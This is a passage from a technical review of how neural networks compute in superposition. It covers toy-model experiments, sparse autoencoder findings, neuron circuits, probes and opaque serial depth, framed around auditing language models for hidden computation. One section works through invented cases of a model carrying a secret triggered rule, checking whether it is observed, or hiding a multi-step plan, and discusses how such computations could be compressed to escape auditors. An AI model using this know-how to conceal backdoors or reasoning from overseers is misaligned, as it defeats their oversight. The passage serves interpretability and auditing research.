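Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the embedding. One of them, Stefan Heimersheim, had also worked on the original study. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions overlap by about 0.03, so the residual stream delivers each input together with small amounts of the other 99. The neurons have to correct for this. The task is therefore equivalent to training a plain layer of 50 neurons on the target

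$$\text{ReLU}(x) + Mx,$$

where the matrix $M$ mixes every input into every output.

A plain layer trained on this target reproduced the original results. Without the mixing ($M = 0$), the layer no longer beat the baseline on sparse inputs. When random numbers replaced the embedding's overlaps, the advantage returned and grew as the size of these numbers increased to about 0.03.

Bhagat and colleagues tested whether the mixing only guides training towards a shared solution that would also work without it. They took a network trained with mixing and continued its training on clean targets, and its error immediately returned to the baseline. A network they built by hand from the matrix $M$ alone also beat the baseline, but by less than the trained one. Shi and colleagues point out that the published curves come from single runs without error bars, and that the full mechanism is still unknown.

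### Why the baseline is hard to beat

A short calculation shows why sharing gained nothing on the clean task. If the neurons have no biases and only one input is active and positive, the 50 hidden activations are proportional to that input, and each output is a weighted sum of them. The network's responses to the 100 features form the columns of a 100 × 100 matrix, which has rank at most 50 because every response passes through the same 50 neurons.

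The target is the identity matrix, with 1 for the right output and 0 for all others. By the Eckart–Young theorem, a matrix of rank 50 differs from it by a total squared error of at least 50. The baseline, which ignores 50 features, has an error of exactly 50, so no way of sharing the neurons can do better as long as features are active one at a time.

Mixing changes the target matrix from $I$ to $I + M$, which is weaker than the identity in about half of its directions and stronger in the others. A network can leave out the weak directions with an error of less than 50. This fits Bhagat and colleagues' finding that the neurons mostly read and write the 50 directions that mixing strengthens. Larger mixing also adds error on negative inputs, where the clean target is 0 and the mixed one is not. For random symmetric mixing, a rough calculation gives the best trade-off when the entries of $M$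 are about 0.028, close to the observed 0.03.

The limit applies to squared error and to outputs that are plain weighted sums, so it does not cover the absolute-value network, which has a ReLU on its output that can remove interference.

### Punishing large errors

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection, which also removed the mixing. Each of the 100 inputs was active with 2% probability. When they trained the network on squared error, it computed half the functions almost perfectly and did not compute the rest. When they trained it on the fourth power of the error instead, it computed all 100 functions about equally well.

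The fourth power matters because sharing replaces a few large errors with many small ones. One error of 1 and a hundred errors of 0.1 have the same total squared error, but their fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.01, respectively.

The interference floor given by Borobia and colleagues makes this more precise. With 100 features and 50 neurons, a linear readout at full strength has a mean squared interference of at least 1/99 on each of the other 99 outputs. A network can reduce the interference by scaling all its outputs down to a fraction $g$ of their proper size, which leaves the active output too low by $1-g$. If the interference is the same everywhere, the total errors for a single input of 1 are

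$$(1-g)^2 + g^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-g)^4 + \frac{g^4}{99}$$

for the second and fourth powers.

| Solution | Output for an input of 1 | Squared error | Fourth-power error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve half the features, drop the rest | 1 or 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Share, scaled for squared error | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.063 |
| Share, scaled for fourth-power error | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.0056 |

Under squared error, sharing neurons can at best tie with dropping half the features. Sharing probably does worse once two features can be active at once, because they can disturb each other on shared neurons but not on dedicated ones. Under fourth-power error, sharing is better by a factor of almost 90 in this idealised case. The factor was 28 in the real network, because interference is uneven and several features may be active together. The predicted output of 0.82 is close to the slope of about 0.81 measured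 by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who also explain the low slope as a way of limiting interference.

Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 spread the error evenly across the features, as an exponent of four does. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured unevenness by dividing the standard deviation of the features' errors by their mean. This ratio is 1 if half the features have no error and the others all have the same error. It was 0.999 for squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 for the higher exponents, with almost no variation over ten runs.

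### The shared code

In the network trained on the fourth power, the input weights cluster around 0.34 and −0.02. The large weights connect each feature to 5–7 neurons and each neuron to 10–12 features. Two features share 0.6 neurons on average. When one feature is active, its neurons switch on, and the small negative weights keep the others off. The output weights are nearly a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, which is the standard way to undo a linear map as well as possible.

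Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this account by intervening on the network. They placed one feature's activations on the neurons of a second feature that used the same number of neurons. In every pair they tried, the second feature's output was then the strongest. The set of active neurons, rather than the exact sizes of their activations, therefore identifies the feature.

They also rebuilt the network from its list of connections and three numbers: one weight for connected neurons, one for unconnected neurons, and a scale for the readout. The error rose by only 13%. A list they made up themselves did as well, provided that the overlaps between features were small and even, so training had found one of many good codes. With purely random connections, the error was 1.9 times that of the trained network.

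The code resembles the random sparse connections in Hänni and colleagues' universal-AND layer, but their theorem does not cover this network because its inputs are continuous and its outputs are ReLUs of single features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tried 1,000 features with 500 neurons and again found nearly even errors (0.06 on their measure). When they compressed the 100 inputs into 50 dimensions, so that the inputs were also in superposition, the errors were less even, at 0.20. They checked the errors in these variants but not the mechanism.

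Borobia and colleagues compared training on squared error with training on the fourth power of the error in a larger set of 400 networks, with widths from 50 to 400. The networks in the main set had twice as many features as neurons. After training on squared error, even the best linear readout had 19 to 32 times the minimum interference, because the directions of some features had almost vanished. The best readout's interference was within 0.1% of the minimum when the networks were trained on the fourth power.

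Borobia and colleagues also calculated how many features can be active before a linear readout with a threshold fails to recover some feature on some input. With the fourth power, recovery is possible for up to 4 active features at width 50 and up to 10 at width 400. Untrained random directions reach 3 and 8. Most of what the fourth-power networks achieve is therefore possible without training, and the relative advantage of training shrank as the networks got wider. They can't tell whether this reflects a real limit or the use of the same training budget for all widths.

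Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, found a similar code in a network trained on a different task. The input is a weighted sum of a few tokens from a large vocabulary, and the network has to assign equal probability to those tokens and only those tokens. After training, each token activated a particular small set of neurons. The hidden layer evened out the activations, so a neuron was either on or off no matter how many tokens activated it. A token received the full probability if all its neurons were on.

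A Bloom filter, a data structure that stores a set of items compactly, works this way. It never misses a stored item, but it occasionally reports an absent one when other items switch on all of the absent item's neurons. Gibson's network made such mistakes on a small share of inputs and was nearly exact on the rest. An auditor who looks only for a steady low level of interference would not expect such errors.

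### Dense circuits for pairwise AND

Training also produced a shared solution in Newgas's circuit for universal AND, where every neuron contributes to every output. When three of the 100 inputs are active, only 3 of the 4,950 pairs of inputs have both active, while 291 have one active and 4,656 have neither. Newgas weighted the errors so that these three cases counted equally, because otherwise the pairs with no active input would have dominated training. Like raising errors to the fourth power, this weighting makes small errors on many inactive outputs count for little compared with a missed feature.

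The circuit that training found uses only two weights per neuron, one positive and one negative, in a seemingly random pattern. Typical values are 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs, they respond like this:

| Active inputs | Both weights positive | Only A's weight positive | Only B's weight positive | Both weights negative |
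|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To compute A AND B, the readout averages each group, adds the first and last columns, subtracts the middle two and multiplies by 4. The result is 1 when A and B are both 1, and 0 otherwise. Different combinations of the same four columns give XOR or any other function of two bits. Active inputs other than A and B add noise, which the averaging reduces.

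In Hänni and colleagues' sparse construction, by contrast, most neurons are not used to compute any given AND. Newgas estimates that with $k$ active inputs and $d$ neurons, the variance of the error is of order $k^2/d$ for the dense circuit and $k/(\sqrt d \log^2 m)$ for the sparse one. By this estimate, the dense circuit has less error when $k$ is well below $\sqrt d/\log^2 m$. Its neurons are noisier, but it averages over many more of them.

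This comparison concerns very wide layers and is of little use for understanding the experiment. For 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the formula for the sparse construction gives a connection probability of 0.67 (with natural logarithms), so the construction would not be sparse at that size. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that Newgas used in training, also favours spreading a computation over many neurons. This may explain why the network did not learn one neuron per AND even when it had enough neurons.

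In an earlier post, *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, Newgas froze the hidden layer at random weights and trained only the readout. The error was only a constant factor higher than when the hidden layer was also trained, as Hänni and colleagues' theorem on random layers would suggest. In this experiment, training the hidden layer therefore kept and slightly improved a property that random layers already have, rather than producing a delicate arrangement of weights.

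The circuit also needs sparse inputs. With ten or more active inputs out of 100, training began to give degenerate solutions, especially when there were no more neurons than inputs. One of these solutions returned $0.4\,(x_1 + x_2)$ for each pair instead of computing the AND.

### Output channels in trained weights

*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) looked for output channels in trained networks. An output channel is the set of neurons that Adler and Shavit's construction assigns to an AND. One network had 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and a single output. It was trained to compute whether at least one of eight ANDs was true, with each input belonging to exactly one AND.

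Sorting the input weights by sign revealed the channels. Among neurons that push the output up, the two inputs of an AND had almost identical patterns of weights. Inputs 3 and 11, which belong to the same AND, shared six such neurons with positive weights, while inputs 3 and 4, which belong to different ANDs, shared two. Neurons that push the output down mostly gave the two inputs of an AND opposite signs, so they responded when one input was active without the other.

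The pattern in the weights was clear enough for Adler and colleagues to recover the formula without running the network. They paired each input with the other input whose weights were most similar, ignoring signs. This almost always identified the right partner if the network had seen enough examples to learn its task well. Knowing that the formula consisted of pairs helped a great deal.

A network can share neurons among computations even when it has enough to give each computation its own. With eight ANDs and 16 neurons, training produced overlapping channels, although the network could have used one neuron for each AND. Adler and colleagues suspect that gradient descent is more likely to reach an arrangement with overlapping channels because there are many more of these than arrangements with separate channels.

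To see how many ANDs would fit, they trained networks with 16, 32 and 64 neurons on ANDs of four inputs each, chosen from 32. Each network began making errors once there were about as many ANDs as neurons. By then, the channels had used up the available positive weights. In a network with 32 neurons, about 16 push the output up, and about half of each one's 32 weights are positive, which gives about 256 positive weights. A four-input AND uses four of them in every neuron of its channel, so 32 ANDs can have channels of only two neurons each.

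These networks do not compute in superposition by this report's definition, since they compute no more ANDs than they have neurons. Adler and colleagues say much the same, and add that networks can compute many more ANDs if each AND has only two inputs. Their results show that training can find output channels, but not that it can reach nearly as many features as Adler and Shavit's theorem allows.

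### Recognising pairs of names

A small experiment with names shows that a network can also avoid the computation its neurons were meant to share. Two researchers first designed a network by hand that recognises eight famous athletes. It takes a first name and a last name and reports whether they belong to the same athlete. Each athlete is assigned three of the network's six neurons, and a neuron outputs 1 only if both names connect to it. "Peyton Manning" activates three neurons and "Peyton Ruth" only two, so a threshold of 2.5 separates them. The number of neurons grows with the logarithm of the number of athletes, so 64 athletes would need 12.

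In a trained network of the same size, a couple of neurons worked as in the design. Others worked in pairs and used a different method, which gives each first name a score and the matching last name the opposite score. If Babe has +1, Ruth −1, Peyton +2 and Manning −2, then "Babe Ruth" adds up to 0, but "Peyton Ruth" adds up to 1. One neuron in the pair detects positive totals and the other detects negative ones, and the output of either counts against the names being a correct match.

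With two neurons, this method can handle any number of athletes as long as no two athletes share a name, but it needs precise weights. With 1,000 athletes and scores from 1 to 1,000, the weights for the highest scores must be accurate to better than 0.1%, or the network will confuse neighbouring names. The researchers could reliably train two-neuron networks to reach this solution if they chose suitable starting weights.

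The two neurons recognise many pairs without computing a separate AND for any of them. They show that the names match, but not which athlete they belong to. The neurons that push the output down in Adler and colleagues' network rely on the same kind of cancellation. The number of pairs a network recognises can therefore be much larger than the number of features it computes. For the same reason, a network would not necessarily need superposition or many neurons to detect whether any pair from a long secret list is present.

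### From small networks to large ones

In these experiments, researchers knew the features in advance and could change any activation or weight. They could therefore test a mechanism causally, by moving a feature's activations to other neurons or by rebuilding the network from a short description. Removing the mixing also kept them from mistaking the first compressed-computation network's advantage for superposition.

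These experiments don't establish how often large models use such mechanisms. Most of the networks have a single hidden layer and features that occur independently, and many receive each input on its own coordinate. The outcome also changed with the training objective, and language models learn to assign probabilities to the next token rather than to minimize squared or fourth-power error. The task in Gibson's experiment is the closest to this, but Gibson states that it provides no direct evidence about larger models. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether sharing survives in networks with several layers, and whether anything like Hänni and colleagues' error correction appears there. Newgas's earlier post mentions indirect evidence for circuits of this kind in real language models, but no solid example.

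## Measurements in language models: sparse and dense features

No one knows a language model's features in advance, so researchers have to estimate them, usually with sparse autoencoders. They then change the estimated features to see whether the model's output changes. So far they have done this for only a few functions, such as tracking position in a sentence or making a verb agree with its subject.

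### Directions that are active much of the time

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary consists of latents, each with a direction and an activation that should be zero on most tokens (words or parts of words). Training keeps the number of active latents low, yet some latents are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. For some time it was unclear whether these dense latents reflect something in the model or only a quirk of how autoencoders learn.

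Sun and colleagues tested this on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They trained an autoencoder, found the subspace spanned by the directions of its dense latents, and removed that subspace from the model's activations. A new autoencoder trained on the altered activations had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the new autoencoder learned dense latents again. Dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents gave the same result.

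Dense latents therefore come from the model's activations, not from the training procedure. But the experiment doesn't show that each dense latent corresponds to one feature. The control matched only the number of directions removed, so if the dense directions carry more of the activations' variance, as seems likely, the two removals differed in more than density.

Most of the densest latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Sun and colleagues scored each latent by how close any other latent comes to being its exact opposite, in both the weights that detect it and the weights that write it back. Most latents that were active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9 out of 1. The pattern also appeared in GPT-2 and in a second type of autoencoder.

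These pairs look like the opposite pairs in Elhage and colleagues' small networks, where two sparse features share one dimension, but they probably have a different cause. Two independent features that are each active 30% of the time would be active together so often that a ReLU readout would explain only 57% of their variance. Each pair more likely represents a single quantity that can be positive or negative. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two latents to represent both signs.

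Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents into types:

| What the latents track | Layers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the sentence, paragraph or whole text | Sentence and paragraph mostly before layer 10, whole text throughout | The value along the direction correlates with the distance from the last boundary |
| Content words, such as nouns and verbs, as opposed to words like "the" | Early | Word class predicts the activation with a score of about 0.8 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
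| The current topic | Middle | Adding the direction moves the model's continuation towards that topic |
| How certain the model is of the next token | Last | Removing the direction changes the certainty |
| The first letter of the next token | Last | At least 90 of the 100 tokens the latent affects most start with the same letter |
| The direction in which activations vary most | Throughout | The directions nearly coincide, but the meaning is unknown |

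Several of these functions are useful on almost every token. For example, a model must always track how far into a sentence it is to predict a full stop.

The topic latents have no fixed meaning. In one text, a pair in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from a search for a buyer, and in another it separated healthcare from a press conference. To test whether the model uses these directions, Sun and colleagues strengthened one side of a pair while the model continued a text, and had another language model judge which topic the continuation resembled. For one pair in layer 13, 81.5% of the changes in topic went in the intended direction. The judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when given examples from the same text, and 53% to 80% when given examples from other texts. An auditor who labels such a latent from examples across many texts will therefore get a vague label, even if the latent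 has a specific role in each text.

The certainty latents act indirectly, through a normalisation step that divides the model's last activations by their overall size before the model turns them into scores for the next token. Some directions hardly affect the scores, but a large value along them increases the overall size. The normalisation then shrinks everything else, and the prediction becomes less certain. When Sun and colleagues removed one pair of these latents, the model's predictions became more certain. The effect was much weaker when they held the normalisation factor fixed.

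Features that are often active are poorly suited to superposition, so a model would do best to give them dimensions that other features do not use. It has plenty of room to do this. The percentages that Sun and colleagues report imply somewhat more than 100 dense latents in the last layer, which has 2,304 dimensions. Even if each latent needed its own dimension, they would take up only about 5% of the space. The removal test does not show whether the model keeps these dimensions free of sparse features.

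The types in the table cover less than half of the dense latents. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Even a correctly identified group of dense latents may have the wrong directions. If two features are active on almost every token, any two independent mixtures of them reconstruct the activations equally well, and training for sparsity does little to favor the original pair.

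### Small groups of neurons

Many researchers turned to autoencoders because they considered single neurons too hard to interpret. In 2023, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* had reported that features in early layers were spread over combinations of shared neurons, while some features in middle layers appeared to have dedicated neurons. More recent measurements suggest that neurons are a better unit of analysis than many researchers assumed.

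In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that make a verb agree with its subject in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. After "The secretaries near the cars", for instance, the model should give "have" a higher probability than "has". They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the highest-ranked ones, and set all the others to their average activation. With about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons (0.04%) kept, the preference remained almost completely intact. When they instead set only those 200 to their average activation, it almost disappeared. Circuits made of autoencoder latents were about the same size.

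Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse because they measured a layer's output after the layer had mixed its neurons together. Arora and colleagues measured the neurons before this mixing and ranked them with a more accurate method. Circuits measured after the mixing needed about 100 times as many units as those measured before it.

Arora and colleagues then traced how the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Out of 257 neurons with a large effect, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. Strengthening or weakening a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six. Weakening the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state. On most of 50 similar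 questions, adjusting a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

A small circuit can include polysemantic neurons. The group for Dallas contained one neuron that responds mainly to Houston and another that responds to various places in Texas. The group for saying "Austin" included a neuron described as "words ending in 'un'". The model seems to build its representations of Dallas and Austin from neurons that also serve other purposes. The 200 neurons for verb agreement may also take part in many other circuits, which a test on one task would not reveal.

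The descriptions are weak evidence. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier finding that random directions in a language model seem to have a coherent meaning about as often as neurons do, when judged only by the examples that activate them most. The interventions are better evidence because they show that the model's answer depends on these neurons.

### Overlapping directions that carry unwritten steps

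*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper from Anthropic, examines the unwritten steps of such questions in Claude models. It computes a direction for every token in the model's vocabulary. The direction measures how much an activation raises the chance that the model will produce that token, now or later, averaged over 1,000 texts. There are more tokens than dimensions, so the directions must overlap. In the middle layers, only about 25 of them are meaningfully active at once, and together they account for at most 10% of the activations' variance.

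These directions carry intermediate results that appear in neither the question nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" activates. The researchers swapped its value with that of "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with one unwritten step, such swaps produced the intended new answer in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

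To check whether the direction for "spider" contained some of the answer "8", the researchers also swapped the answers directly. This worked only in later layers, so the model had used the intermediate result before it computed the answer.

A second control represented the unwritten step by the average activation over several texts that implied it, a representation that did not depend on the token directions. Only 10–15% of its variance lay along a few token directions. Exchanging this part alone redirected the answer in 61% of 90 questions, while exchanging the much larger remainder did so in 28%. When the researchers exchanged the remainder and also held the relevant token directions fixed, the rate fell to 6%.

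Different computations can use the same direction. Exchanging the direction for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match China. Across 192 tests with countries, months, animals and numbers, such exchanges worked 76 times, and 101 times at double strength. They worked best for countries and worst for numbers. Either this sharing is common but not universal, or the token directions only partly match the ones the model uses.

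Other computations do not depend on these token directions, even when they use the same information. In a Spanish passage, swapping the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one changed the author the model named from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish. It could also break lines at a regular width, which requires tracking the number of characters, without activating any token directions for numbers. When asked for the number of characters, it did activate number directions, and swapping them changed its answer.

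The researchers also removed the ten most active token directions at each position, except those for tokens the model was about to write. In the strongest version of the test, accuracy fell almost to zero on two-step questions but hardly changed on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification.

An auditor could thus use a fairly small set of directions to read some of the reasoning that a model never puts into words. But the line-width example shows that a model can act on a quantity that does not appear in those directions. The method also covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, unless it is extended.

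### XORs that a probe can read

The experiments with neurons and token directions changed activations and observed the output, whereas a probe only reads activations. Probes can detect functions that the model has no obvious reason to compute. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, gives an example from LLaMA-2-13B, another open model from Meta.

Marks took true and false statements about the locations of cities, half of which contained the word "not", and put "Alice:" in front of some and "Bob:" in front of the others. A linear probe could read the XOR of "starts with Alice" and "contains 'not'" almost perfectly on statements it had not seen in training. The same held for the XOR of whether a text contained "true" or "false" and whether it contained "banana" or "shed".

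The benchmark for such a probe is 75% accuracy, because the OR of the two features, which a linear readout can easily compute, agrees with the XOR in three of the four possible cases. LLaMA-2-13B clearly exceeded this, but other models may not. In the discussion under *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, one reader reported at most 75% on a similar test with product reviews in a different model, but had low confidence in the result. In another check, on the very small model Pythia-70m, accuracy exceeded 75% only in the last layer at one point in training.

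One explanation is that XORs are useful. A model needs XOR with "not" to work out whether a negated statement is true. A model may also compute many combinations early on, before it is settled which ones later layers will need. With two features and their XOR available, a linear readout can produce any function of the two. Usefulness is a less convincing explanation for the XOR of "true" and "banana", and the model could not compute every combination, because a thousand features have about 500,000 pairwise XORs but around $10^{301}$ XORs of any number of features.

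The rival explanation is that XORs are a by-product. Suppose two features $a$ and $b$ have the directions $u$ and $v$, but the model represents $a$ slightly differently when $b$ is also active:

$$h = a\,u + b\,v + ab\,\delta.$$

The small shift $\delta$ makes $ab$, the AND of the two features, readable, which makes their XOR readable too. Such shifts could arise whenever two features share neurons or attention heads. For instance, a neuron already strongly activated by $b$ may respond differently to $a$. On this account, readable XORs are a kind of systematic interference. Marks gave the most weight to a related idea, in which a probe combines many useful features that each correlate slightly with $ab$.

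To test whether any large network would produce readable XORs, Marks shuffled the weights within each part of LLaMA-2-13B. "Alice" and "not" were still readable, but their XOR was not readable beyond the 75% benchmark, so training must contribute something. This result is compatible with the theorem that a random layer makes every AND readable, because the theorem only guarantees that a suitable readout exists in a wide enough layer, and a probe with about 2,400 training examples may not find it. One reader's simulation also suggests that training matters. In small random networks, XORs became readable only if the input contained many copies of each feature, as a trained transformer's activations often do.

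The shuffling experiment rules out size and randomness alone as the source of the XORs. It does not show whether the XORs are useful themselves or are by-products of other useful computation, because shuffling would destroy them in either case. Removing an XOR direction and checking whether the model's output changes could distinguish these possibilities, but none of these tests did so.

Whether a model's activations encode XORs of features matters to auditors who rely on probes. Suppose an auditor trains a probe for true statements on texts that never contain "not". On those texts, "true" and "true XOR contains 'not'" have the same value, so if both were equally strong in the activations, the probe would learn their sum. On texts with "not", the two parts would cancel, and the probe would do no better than chance.

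Real probes usually do better than that. In Marks's data, a truth probe trained on Alice's statements also worked on Bob's, though probes transferred less well from statements without "not" to statements with it. XOR directions seem weaker than those of the basic features. "Alice" and "not" appeared among the three directions in which the activations varied most, while their XOR appeared only from about the sixth.

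Newgas found a similar difference in the small network that computes ANDs. Reading XOR from the groups of neurons requires weights of up to 13.3, compared with 4 for an original input. Probe training usually penalises large weights, so it favours the original input over XOR.

### What sparse dictionaries miss

Dictionaries leave part of the activations unexplained. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B and compared them with versions that could learn much less. In one version, the directions stayed completely fixed at random values. In another, each direction could move, but its overlap with its random starting point had to stay at 0.8 or above, where 1 means that it has not moved. The restricted versions scored almost as well as the ordinary ones:

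| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | Restricted version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the activations' variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well verbal descriptions predict a latent's activations | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting named concepts from a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A good score on these tests therefore does not prove that a dictionary has found the model's features. One reason is that even random directions offer many ways to approximate an activation when the dictionary has 73,728 of them in 2,304 dimensions and uses 160 at a time.

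When the directions could move, the comparison is less damaging to ordinary autoencoders than it may seem. A direction with an overlap of 0.8 with its starting direction can still have an overlap of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that start. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by only 0.02, so the restricted autoencoder could learn a great deal. The version with completely fixed directions is the harder test for ordinary autoencoders, and Korznikov and colleagues report that it also remained competitive.

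They also tested the autoencoders on artificial activations, for which they knew the true features. They generated these activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the autoencoders the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. The autoencoders found almost exclusively the most common features.

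This test is probably harder than the real problem. The formula for recovering sparse features with an optimisation method, $2k\log(m/k)$, gives about 200 dimensions for 20 active features out of 3,200, but the test had only 100. For 160 active features out of 73,728, it gives about 1,960, which is below the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. Still, when all features were equally common, one type of autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them in the same 100 dimensions, so crowding does not fully explain the failures. The bias towards common features is more worrying for an auditor, because a feature that detects a secret trigger would be rare.

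The 15% of variance in Gemma's activations that the ordinary autoencoder left unexplained could also matter more than its size suggests. In the Claude models, the token directions that carried unwritten steps accounted for at most 10% of the variance, though there is no evidence that the unexplained part of Gemma's activations contains anything similar.

Rewarding sparsity can also make a dictionary describe a dense computation incorrectly. A model could represent the seven days of the week as points on a circle and add days by rotating the circle. Both coordinates would be nonzero for most days. An autoencoder that followed this scheme would need four latents, one for each direction of each coordinate. Usually two would be active at a time, and their activations would add up to about 1.27 on average. An autoencoder with one latent per day would need seven, but only one would be active at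 a time, with an activation of 1. Both dictionaries would reconstruct the points perfectly, but training for sparsity favours the second. An auditor would then find seven separate features and could easily miss the rotation.

Some researchers have penalized autoencoders for using dense latents. Sun and colleagues' removal test is an argument against this, since the density is in the model. Under a penalty, a dense quantity would stay dense, and the autoencoder would have to describe it through other latents or leave it unexplained. Sun and colleagues suggest methods that allow dense subspaces or look for sparsity in the parameters instead of the activations.

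### No true features to compare with

Korznikov and colleagues could count the features their autoencoders had missed only because they had generated the data themselves. For a language model, no one knows the true features, or even how many there are. Researchers choose the number of latents in a dictionary before training, so it doesn't show how many features the model has.

Whether a language model computes in superposition depends on that number and can't be determined from a small circuit for one task or from a polysemantic neuron. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from limited capacity and how much from other causes.

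The choice of tasks also limits the evidence. Researchers traced verb agreement and state capitals because they knew beforehand which steps the model would have to take and could prepare matching inputs. An auditor looking for a hidden computation would not know its steps or which inputs trigger it.

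## Tests of how much reasoning models can do without writing it down

The proofs and the small trained networks suggest that a computation is easy for a network to compress, and so to conceal, if it is shallow, rarely active and tolerant of small errors. It is hard to compress if it is deep, keeps many features active at once, or changes its answer whenever a single input bit changes, as parity does. This is an inference that has not been proved for language models, but researchers can test part of it by asking models multi-step questions and having them answer without writing anything first.

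### Three invented examples

Suppose a model recommends a certain investment fund whenever a question about savings mentions a certain small town. The rule is a single AND, so it needs only one layer and adds almost nothing to the number of active features. But an AND gate can misfire when only one of its inputs is active. The gate in the earlier example, with 100 active features and a width of 10,000, did so in about one of 5,000 such cases. Questions about savings are far more common than mentions of the town, so most of the recommendations could be false alarms. Raising the threshold from 1.5 to 1.7 reduces misfires to about one in 2.7 million cases with one active input, but the gate then misses about 2% of the cases where both are active, which may be acceptable for a secret rule.

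If a model constantly checked whether someone was observing it, the result would matter on every token. It would therefore be a dense feature, best kept in its own dimension, which would take up only 0.04% of the 2,304 dimensions in Gemma 2 2B. The evidence behind the check could take up much more space. If the model kept 50 separate cues active alongside 100 ordinary features, every gate that reads from the same vector would need about 50% more width. A network would therefore do best to reduce the evidence to a single number. An auditor could list a layer's dense features, although Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of those they found. The model could also run the check only before a risky action, which would make the check another rule with a rare cue.

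A ten-step plan is hard for a model because of its depth if each step needs the result of the one before. If every step succeeds 90% of the time, all ten succeed only 35% of the time. The difficulty disappears if the model is allowed to write down each result, as in the parity experiments. It also shrinks if the steps can run in parallel, or if the model has seen the whole plan in training and only has to recall it.

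### How much computation fits before a token

A transformer produces text one token at a time, and while it computes each token, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. To return a result to the first layer, the model has to write it as a token and read it back. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a measure based on this constraint. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of elementary operations between two points that a human can read, where each operation has to wait for the previous one. Operations that run in parallel add no depth, so adding 1,024 numbers in pairs takes ten rounds and has a depth of ten.

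The exact depth is usually too hard to find, because there might be a shallower way to compute the same function, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models. The bound is 4,490 for the model with one billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion, so it grows much more slowly than the number of parameters. A larger model can even have a lower bound if it is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only some of the parameters in a layer. The same automated method gave a bound of 4,096 for one such design with 91 billion parameters and 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

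Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, define more precisely which points count as readable and give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

$$L\,\bigl(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17\bigr),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ the width and $S$ the number of tokens in the text. For a model with 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, it gives the following depths:

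| Design | Depth |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 6,880 |
| The same with twice the width | 7,200 |
| The same layers run twice (a looped transformer) | 13,760 |
| 100 steps of reasoning in activations instead of text | 688,000 |

According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000, and the figure has grown slowly over the years.

These numbers count additions and multiplications, not steps of reasoning. Recalling one fact may take several layers. If it took four, the 80-layer model could chain at most 20 facts, whatever its width. Sheffield and colleagues also consider the high depth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, a flaw in their definition, because it comes from long chains of very small calculations.

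Complexity theory gives some reason to expect that planning needs depth. Under widely believed conjectures, certain problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable number of steps have no shallow circuit, however many operations run in parallel. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that planning a series of decisions with uncertain outcomes is one such problem. The result concerns problems of growing size, so it does not establish whether a ten-step plan is too long for a particular model.

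### Chains of facts

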